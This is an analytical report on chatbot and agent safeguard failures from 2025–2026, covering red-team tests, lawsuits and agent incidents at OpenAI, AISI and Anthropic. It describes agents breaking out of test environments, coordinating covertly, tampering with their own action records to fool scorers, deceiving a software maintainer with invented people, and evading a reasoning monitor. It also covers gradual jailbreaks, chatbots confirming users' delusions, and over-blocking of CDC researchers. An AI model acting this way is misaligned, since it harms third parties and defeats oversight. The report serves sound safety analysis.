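The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, worked with the broadcaster CNN to test ten popular chatbots and published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. In November and December 2025, its researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Posing as teenagers was realistic in one respect, since 64% of American teenagers have used a chatbot, according to a Pew figure in Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

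The CCDH researchers planted clues to their purpose, whereas GAO's investigators disguised theirs. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes prompts that included racist hints and terms used by violent misogynists, which would have given an attentive reader reason to worry about the user.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Across all ten, CCDH found "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouragement of violence in 12%.

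Results varied widely between chatbots. Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If each chatbot contributed the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged it about 5% of the time on average.

These percentages depend on what counts as actionable assistance. The answers that CCDH criticised range from a map of a high school's campus to advice about rifles, and in seven cases Character.AI encouraged violence. A campus map is often public and has many innocent uses, but it becomes troubling because of what the supposed boy had already said. Counting only hard-to-find information would probably give a total much lower than 75%, though it seems unlikely to put Perplexity level with Claude.

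Such scores also don't show that the advice was correct or would have made an attack easier. GAO checked far fewer conversations but did much more to find out whether the information would work.

The scores also don't measure how the chatbots would treat a harmless question. All the scenarios simulated planned violence, so a chatbot that refused everything would have received the best score. A fuller test would have included children who ask about the same buildings or weapons for a school project.

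Even with these limits, the results are strong evidence that chatbots can respond to warning signs, since at least one did so most of the time. Others available at the same time almost never did. Their makers may have lacked the skill, but more likely they gave this kind of conversation less attention. After the tests, Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer models.

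Claude did best in CCDH's study, but a few months later GAO got past its safeguards too. The two studies tested different things, and a guardrail can make harmful answers much rarer for people who ask openly while still failing against people who know how to disguise a request. Of the four meanings of "achievable", Claude came closer to the second than its competitors did, and GAO's test concerned the third.

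### Cisco's biology test

In July 2026, Cisco's researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five messages by approaching the subject gradually. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the test and gives success rates from 8% to 88% across 15 models.

Those numbers may not be specific to biology. Cisco's report, *Proprietary Problems*, gives the same number of models and the same range for attacks over several messages in general. A success rate for all kinds of forbidden requests would be a poor guide to requests about biological weapons, which companies guard against more carefully than most. A success rate also doesn't measure whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon. Cisco's commercial interest is another reason to want an independent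 check.

### From a successful test to a real attack

A covert test can refute a company's claim that its guardrails never fail, because one counterexample is enough. Such tests are much less useful for estimating how often guardrails fail in practice. GAO's investigators worked for hours to get past the safeguards, and CCDH's researchers wrote every prompt around a violent scenario, so neither group used the chatbots as the public typically does.

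Harmful answers also reach people outside tests. The Next Web reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. But these users were a tiny share of ChatGPT's total, and some were probably only curious.

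Harm is even harder to establish. According to Security Management, investigators' records show that the attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives. The records can't show whether he would have managed without it. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions users in Yemen who tried to build missiles with Anthropic's model and, according to Anthropic, failed.

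An attacker also has to get past defences that have nothing to do with AI. Someone must buy the materials, assemble them and reach the target without being caught. Walsh remarked that a chatbot can't go to the shop for him. Homeland Security Newswire argues that the importance of GAO's findings depends on these other defences, and that most of them are unfinished. If that is right, companies and governments can't treat a weak guardrail as harmless just because other defences exist. Governments could also reduce the danger by strengthening those defences, even if patient attackers can always get past the guardrails.

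## Cases in which ordinary users were harmed

In the best-known cases of harm to the public, users mostly didn't have to work hard to get past a chatbot's guardrails the way covert testers do. Some of the chatbots lacked a guardrail that would have helped, and others had one that was too weak or too broad.

### Grok and photographs of real people

In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes the results as photo-realistic. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* reports that simple text prompts were enough, so users didn't need a jailbreak.

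The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those showed people who presented as women. A tool that produces this many images of one kind does not have a working guardrail against them, even if some of them showed invented people or users who wanted such a picture of themselves.

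X first put the responsibility on its users. *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026) reports that when the BBC asked for comment, X pointed to a statement from the start of January about people who used or prompted Grok. An early restriction left the image tools available to paying subscribers. Critics quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring called this "monetizing abuse".

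X introduced its main restriction on 14 January. Radio Royal quotes X as saying that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paid subscribers. X also blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal. Crowell & Moring describe the editing ban as limited to those countries too. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* describes it as worldwide, which fits X's wording better.

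Despite the restrictions, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The restrictions reportedly covered the chatbot's public posts but not the Grok Assistant, another way to use the same chatbot on X.

Regulators had moved quickly for regulators. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide on the day Ofcom's investigation began. California disclosed an investigation hours before X announced its main restriction, according to Tech Digest's *Grok AI Blocks Sexualised Images of Real People as Regulatory Pressure Mounts*. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's measures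 but kept its investigation open. On 3 February, it set out the limits of the UK's Online Safety Act in dealing with AI chatbots.

### Could X have stopped the images sooner?

Shortly before the main restriction, Grok was defended in a statement, quoted by Taylor Wessing, on the grounds that unexpected results came from "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts". That may explain a few images, but it can't explain most of them if a plain request was enough to produce them.

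The country-by-country block is the best evidence that X had a choice, because if Grok can refuse to make a certain picture in one country, the company has the technology to refuse it in others. X's owner, Elon Musk, objected to British moves against the service, calling them "any excuse for censorship".

Part of the problem was technical. A filter has to detect whether a picture shows a real person and how revealing the clothing is. Judging by the reports from 15 January, X's filter seems to have missed some cases even where X meant to block them. Blocking only nonconsensual images would also require knowing whether the person had agreed, which the picture doesn't show. But X could have refused to undress anyone, even though this would have blocked some legitimate uses. Swimwear shops would have lost a convenience, which is minor compared with the harm to the people in the photographs.

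Product choice explains the images better than a lack of technical control does. X applied its main restriction nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, and nothing in the public record suggests that it first had to invent a new technique. The campaigner Andrea Miotti, however, cited the images to Canadian legislators as a sign that developers can't control their systems, according to openparliament.ca.

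### One new instruction

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 had a different cause: its developer, then called xAI, had instructed the chatbot not to avoid "claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler." This account comes from *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) memo arguing that current techniques can't make far more capable AI safe.

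xAI's instruction required claims to be well substantiated, so Grok's posts were not what the company had asked for. Musk complained that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which suggests that users encouraged some of the posts. But users can always encourage a chatbot to say terrible things, and developers have to expect that.

A company can change a system prompt within minutes, but the change can cause a new failure just as quickly. Engineers can't predict from an instruction's wording how a model will behave across millions of conversations, so they have to test it on a large sample of posts before releasing it. Either xAI didn't run such a test, or its test missed the problem.

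MIRI reports that Musk tried to fix Grok by changing its system prompt, but failed and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, which xAI did not want. xAI eventually instructed it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects.

MIRI concludes that developers can only patch particular symptoms because they don't understand the cause. The later instruction looks like such a patch, since it stops one way of copying Musk's opinions without changing whatever made the model copy them. The episode is good evidence that developers can't reliably predict the effect of a small change. It is weaker evidence that they can't stop a specific behaviour once they have seen it, because they can withdraw a bad instruction or block the resulting posts.

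### The Raine suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Oregon later filed its own suit, repeating many of the allegations. The state alleges that ChatGPT gave Raine practical help with his preparations and offered to help write a note. ChatGPT also allegedly discouraged him when he wanted to leave signs that might lead someone to stop him, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

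The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them (Fortune, 2025). If that is true, the detector worked, and the failure was in how OpenAI had set the system to respond.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it about suicidal thoughts he had had years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). These claims are compatible with the parents' account of the conversations, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous help in another. The referrals show that a safeguard existed, but not that it was adequate.

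Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's argument that any harm came at least partly from Raine's "misuse" or "improper use" of ChatGPT. This legal defence concerns who is responsible. Raine was still the person the safeguard was meant to protect, rather than an attacker such as a thief or a terrorist.

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promised to strengthen them. One possible reason, suggested by Wolf and colleagues' work on long prompts, is that hours of despairing messages and sympathetic replies might outweigh a model's safety training. Most tests use short conversations, so they would miss this.

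### What courts have decided

No court had established the allegations by mid-October 2026, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The rulings known so far concern procedure. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 suits, including Raine's, and paused them until a single judge could take charge. By June the group had grown to at least 18.

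Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed the estate's suit to continue. OpenAI had argued that it duplicated another suit in state court, but Seeborg found the two different enough for both to proceed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

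State governments sued later. Florida filed in June, eight more states on 14 October, and Oregon on 17 November, asking for at least $2 billion. Among other things, the eight states want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

The number of suits exaggerates how much independent evidence there is. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight state complaints share lawyers and large identical passages. The complaints are therefore closer to one investigation than to eight separate ones.

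### Have the changes since then worked?

OpenAI has added parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August 2026, a year after the Raine suit, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger guardrails. The company told reporters in October that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep adding safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

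The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. According to Oregon's suit, the chatbot offered no hotline, professional or medical resource in 25% of cases. That is a high rate for a product designed for teenagers, but without the same test on the old version, it can't show whether the new one is better. The test also measured only whether the chatbot mentioned help. OpenAI says ChatGPT did that more than 100 times for Raine, so a perfect score would not have meant that a user was safe.

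The family of another teenager, Mathias Habib, is suing OpenAI over conversations that took place after the company promised to strengthen its safeguards. Mathias, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If their account is right, the changes made by then had not solved the problem. A single case can't show whether such failures had become rarer.

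Some of the missing protections needed no new research. Oregon alleges that until August 2026, anyone over 13 could sign up without proof of parental consent, and that younger children could open accounts without an age check. Other plaintiffs claim that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many suits, into one week so that it could launch before a Google product. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* traces that claim to complaints from November 2025. If the plaintiffs can prove these allegations, they will have good evidence that the protections were missing because of commercial choices rather than technical limits.

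Alerting parents or the police is harder because it requires identifying which conversations are dangerous. Suicidal crises are rare among all conversations, so even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. A false alarm could expose a private conversation or send police to someone's home. Trained staff can check the alarms first, but they can't always tell from a transcript what someone will do.

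The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University makes a similar complaint about violence. Her suit alleges that ChatGPT either failed to connect the warning signs or was never properly designed to recognise them. Outsiders usually can't tell which is true. The companies' internal documents could help show which, and the lawsuits may make some of them public.

### Where the figure of 76,000 a day comes from

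*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often chatbots might distort a user's sense of reality. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

A small Claude model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. A conversation counted as severe if the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.076%, were rated severe.

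Sharma and colleagues estimated 76,000 such conversations a day by applying the 0.076% rate to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. They call that volume conservative because ChatGPT alone has over 800 million weekly users. The estimate also assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, where risky exchanges are rare, so a chatbot that people use more for personal matters might well have a higher rate.

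The ratings may also be wrong. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with people's and found that over 95% were within one step of each other. That is a loose test on a four-step scale, since a "moderate" conversation rated as "severe" would pass. The real rate is so low that if the model had wrongly rated just 0.04% of all conversations as severe, more than half of the 76,000 would be mistakes. The first filter made the opposite error, missing about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

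The figure describes a potential for distortion, but MIRI's memo makes it look like a count of cases by citing it directly after claiming that 2025 saw "an outbreak of AI-caused psychosis". Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as users acting on false beliefs, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true rate is higher because users often don't return to tell the chatbot what they did. But a transcript can't show whether someone would have held the same belief without a chatbot.

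Chatbots distorted users' view of reality mainly by agreeing with what they already believed, and less by inventing things. In some conversations, Claude answered elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users often asked for this reassurance, and the problem usually grew as the conversation continued. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their view of reality or lead them to hand their judgement to the chatbot.

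That last result is worrying because developers use human approval to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers during training. Its developers had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the riskier answer a higher score. A company could therefore make this problem worse while its user satisfaction scores improve. A better filter alone wouldn't fix that, because training would still reward the behaviour the filter is meant to catch.

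### Blocked during an outbreak

Guardrails can also harm people by refusing legitimate requests. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous virus that rodents carry. It gives the incident only one sentence and doesn't say how long the block lasted or whether it delayed the response to the outbreak, so the harm could have ranged from an annoyance to a serious loss of time.

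Anthropic had reason to be cautious. In September 2026 it described five cases of worrying biological research with Claude. In one, a user linked to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models, according to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic still couldn't determine whether the researchers it had blocked meant any harm. In assessing them, it relied partly on their attempts to hide their locations and activities.

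The CDC's researchers presumably had no reason to hide who they were, and a company can check that someone works for a public health agency. Developers already knew one fix for this kind of error, since they give some vetted users broader access. Vetting does little for a scientist at a small foreign university, whose credentials are harder to check, and it creates accounts that spies or thieves would want to steal. Anthropic's looser biology rules of August 2026 may have helped a wider group of users.

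### The cases by cause

| Case | Attacker | Safeguard at the time | Repair | Did it hold? | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Malicious users, but no jailbreak needed | Very weak | Main restriction after about three weeks | Gaps reported the next day | Product choice |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | None needed, though users may have encouraged some posts | Training and system prompt | Changes to instructions | Deeper problems remained, according to Musk | A change with effects xAI didn't foresee |
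| Suicides after long chats (alleged) | None | Referrals to help | Several changes, with a teen version after a year | Unclear | Disputed: technical weakness, commercial choice or both |
| Delusions that chatbots confirmed | None | Safety training | No proven fix | Unknown | Training that rewards agreement |
| Blocked CDC researchers | None | Too broad | Vetted access and narrower rules | Unknown | Deliberate caution and difficulty telling users apart |

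None of these harms is known to have required an expert to defeat a strong guardrail. They are therefore weak evidence of how well the best safeguards resist attack, and better evidence of what happens when companies leave safeguards out, misjudge a change or reward the wrong behaviour. Better engineering could prevent many such failures even without progress against jailbreaks. The cases in which a chatbot confirmed a user's delusions are the hardest to blame on neglect, because a developer can cause this behaviour while trying to make the chatbot more helpful.

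### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of times one could have happened. Published cases give neither. Most conversations are private, and a bad answer becomes public only if someone notices it, connects it with a harm, and goes to a journalist or a lawyer. Families who found nothing in the chat history don't sue, and neither do people who think a chatbot saved their lives.

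Some failures are also much easier to see than others. Grok posted its images where anyone could count them. But a scientist who is wrongly refused will usually complain to a colleague and try another tool, so over-blocking is probably far more common than news reports suggest.

Deaths are also hard to attribute to a chatbot, because some would have happened anyway. At roughly the worldwide suicide rate of nine per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. There could therefore be dozens of lawsuits whether a chatbot raises the number of suicides, lowers it, or raises the risk for some people and lowers it for others.

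## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

A chatbot's forbidden answer usually does harm only after a person has asked for it, read it or acted on it. An agent can do harm directly, for example by breaking into a computer, even if no user wants it to. Refusal training helps little when the original request is legitimate and the agent later, perhaps hours into the task, chooses a way of finishing that nobody approved.

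Most of the known incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where agents had instructions to attack something and attacked the wrong target. A command that is correct against a practice machine can be a crime against a company's server, so a monitor can stop the crime only if someone has specified in advance which machines the agent may access.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a secret piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were supposed to work in a closed environment with no internet access.

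METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to some of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

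About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in, though some only briefly. That share is probably too high for agents in general, because many of the 533 had come to the board while looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 3.5% of them joined the attack, but most of the others probably never found the messages. The 90% figure is therefore a better guide to how these agents behaved when they had the opportunity.

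### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. Early accounts suggested instead that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) said in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes agents that tried to find solutions online.

Within hours, the agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to make a fake success look real, and they attacked Hugging Face, a real company, to search for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing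 in the flag.

METR found no intent to harm Hugging Face, but the agents were trying to defeat the process that judges them, which is more worrying than a search for answers. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of a way to do it. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. This is only slightly reassuring, because developers rely on automated scorers to train and test their models.

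Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and an honest agent given one would have had to report that it had failed. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates METR could study and could remove confidential details from METR's report. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read in full, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR didn't catch the model lying, but could not rule out that it had.

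### Missed warnings and rewarded cheating

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. In late June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents overloaded the service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

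Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Better security might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do. METR reports that the agents had been instructed to use only the intended flaw, and that they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. Many joined anyway because they expected it to help the other agents.

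OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that this kind of behaviour had become more common as training went on. OpenAI had therefore been unintentionally teaching the model to break out of its limits, and repairing the servers would not undo that training.

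### What the missing safeguards would have changed

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had run them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The incident therefore doesn't show that those classifiers fail. METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this.

OpenAI later measured how often a model in ExploitGym attacked systems outside its task. Giving the model the system prompt and software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also tried a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

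These results are encouraging, but they are preliminary and come from the company responsible for the incident. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a product with many users. If, hypothetically, 5% of unprotected runs exceeded their instructions, 0.05% of protected runs still would, or 500 in every million.

Developers also have a good reason to keep running new models without these safeguards, since they need to know what the models can do. A model may therefore have the fewest safeguards early on, when its developer knows least about it.

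### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI had a similar incident later the same month. It gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran the test 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations across ten of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

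AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI also hadn't told them what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules.

These faults explain how the agents could reach real people, but they don't fully explain the deception. Some agents went outside the challenge's bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI had assumed that models with safety training might not need an explicit ban on deceiving strangers. It still doesn't know when the agents realised their actions were real, or how much they treated the situation as fictional.

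Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). This difference is a reason to suspect that Mythos 5 behaves worse, but the evidence is weaker because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally likely to misbehave, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so that figure overstates the evidence.

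Overall, agents exceeded their scope in about 8% of the runs. These were difficult hacking tasks in which agents had internet access and safeguards were turned off, so the rate would be a poor estimate for an agent that books flights.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Real-time monitoring of the agents could have caught the behaviour sooner, but AISI had none in place.

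### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Two days after OpenAI first disclosed its incident, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, that it had missed in its first search.

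An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, in which Claude had to find a secret on an invented company's network. The prompt said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

The three models in the original disclosure behaved differently:

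- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented one. It continued even after recognising that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It then used stolen login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

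Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models seemed to have taken the prompt as true, and the newest model had stopped without being instructed to.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement after further experiments. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but hardly changed its behaviour, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when shown the same computer outputs without the rest of the transcript.

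Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the company had relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs. The research model's good behaviour was also less impressive than it had seemed, since the model usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic restarted it.

The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they continued despite signs that the systems were real. Anthropic's change of mind is also a reason to be cautious about first reports of such incidents. An investigator can find a bad network setting in a day, but may need weeks of experiments to understand why a model acted as it did.

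In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always said first that they were in a simulation, which was true, so they might behave better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also called its environment a simulation when it attacked real systems.

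As in the other tests, Anthropic had left out the cybersecurity safeguards it uses in its public products. It found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three original incidents. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Monitors that evaluate actions without relying on the model's explanation don't have that weakness.

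### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

In this case the problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct, and OpenAI caught it before release. Its seriousness depends on how often the model left its scope, what it did outside that scope, and whether its safeguards were on. OpenAI has released models with milder forms of the same fault, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which often looked for ways around barriers in the company's office tests. Astra may have been more dangerous, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer.

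In another OpenAI incident that month, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The restriction was faulty because of OpenAI's mistake, but the model itself tried to get around it. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which those models used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

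OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not delay new releases for long. The company had probably resumed at least some testing of its strongest models by then. The release doesn't show when training resumed, because OpenAI could have trained GPT-6.2 before the pause.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests in July. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company announced their return on 31 August, with new rules for outside testers, and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

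### Did companies with safer chatbots have safer agents?

In FAR.AI's tests, Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots resisted jailbreaks much better than Google's and SpaceXAI's. Yet all the agents identified in these incidents ran on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Taken at face value, this suggests that the companies with stronger chatbot safeguards had more trouble with their agents.

The comparison is misleading, partly because the testers had switched off many of the safeguards used in the public chatbots. The incidents in the cybersecurity tests are therefore weak evidence of whether those safeguards would control agents. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have had more incidents because their models were better at hacking, or because the companies tested them more.

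Disclosure is an even bigger problem, because a company that never searches its records can appear to have had no incidents. When US Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic, it pointed out that the earliest breach in the company's first disclosure had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking, but it began only after OpenAI's announcement.

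The published numbers don't allow a fair comparison either. METR counted about 700 attacking agents at OpenAI, but OpenAI hasn't published exactly how many agents it launched. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, but many came from training or from tests unrelated to hacking, so dividing incidents by transcripts would make Anthropic's models look far safer than they were in the tests that went wrong.

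AISI's test is the best available comparison because it gave models from both companies the same kind of challenge. Mythos 5 did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did equally well in FAR.AI's ranking, which gave no reason to expect such a difference, though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are different products. The other five models in AISI's test took none of the 19 actions. They may have respected their limits, or they may not have been capable enough to take such actions.

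METR has called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were on and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder. Its work at OpenAI did not cover whether training caused it. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR examine its four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

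## Whether failure at simple harms shows that stronger systems cannot be controlled

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, users found that it would explain how to hot-wire a car if they wrote the request in a simple computer encoding. OpenAI had worked hard to prevent such answers, and its failure worried Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, more than the risk of car theft did. He concluded that "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs".

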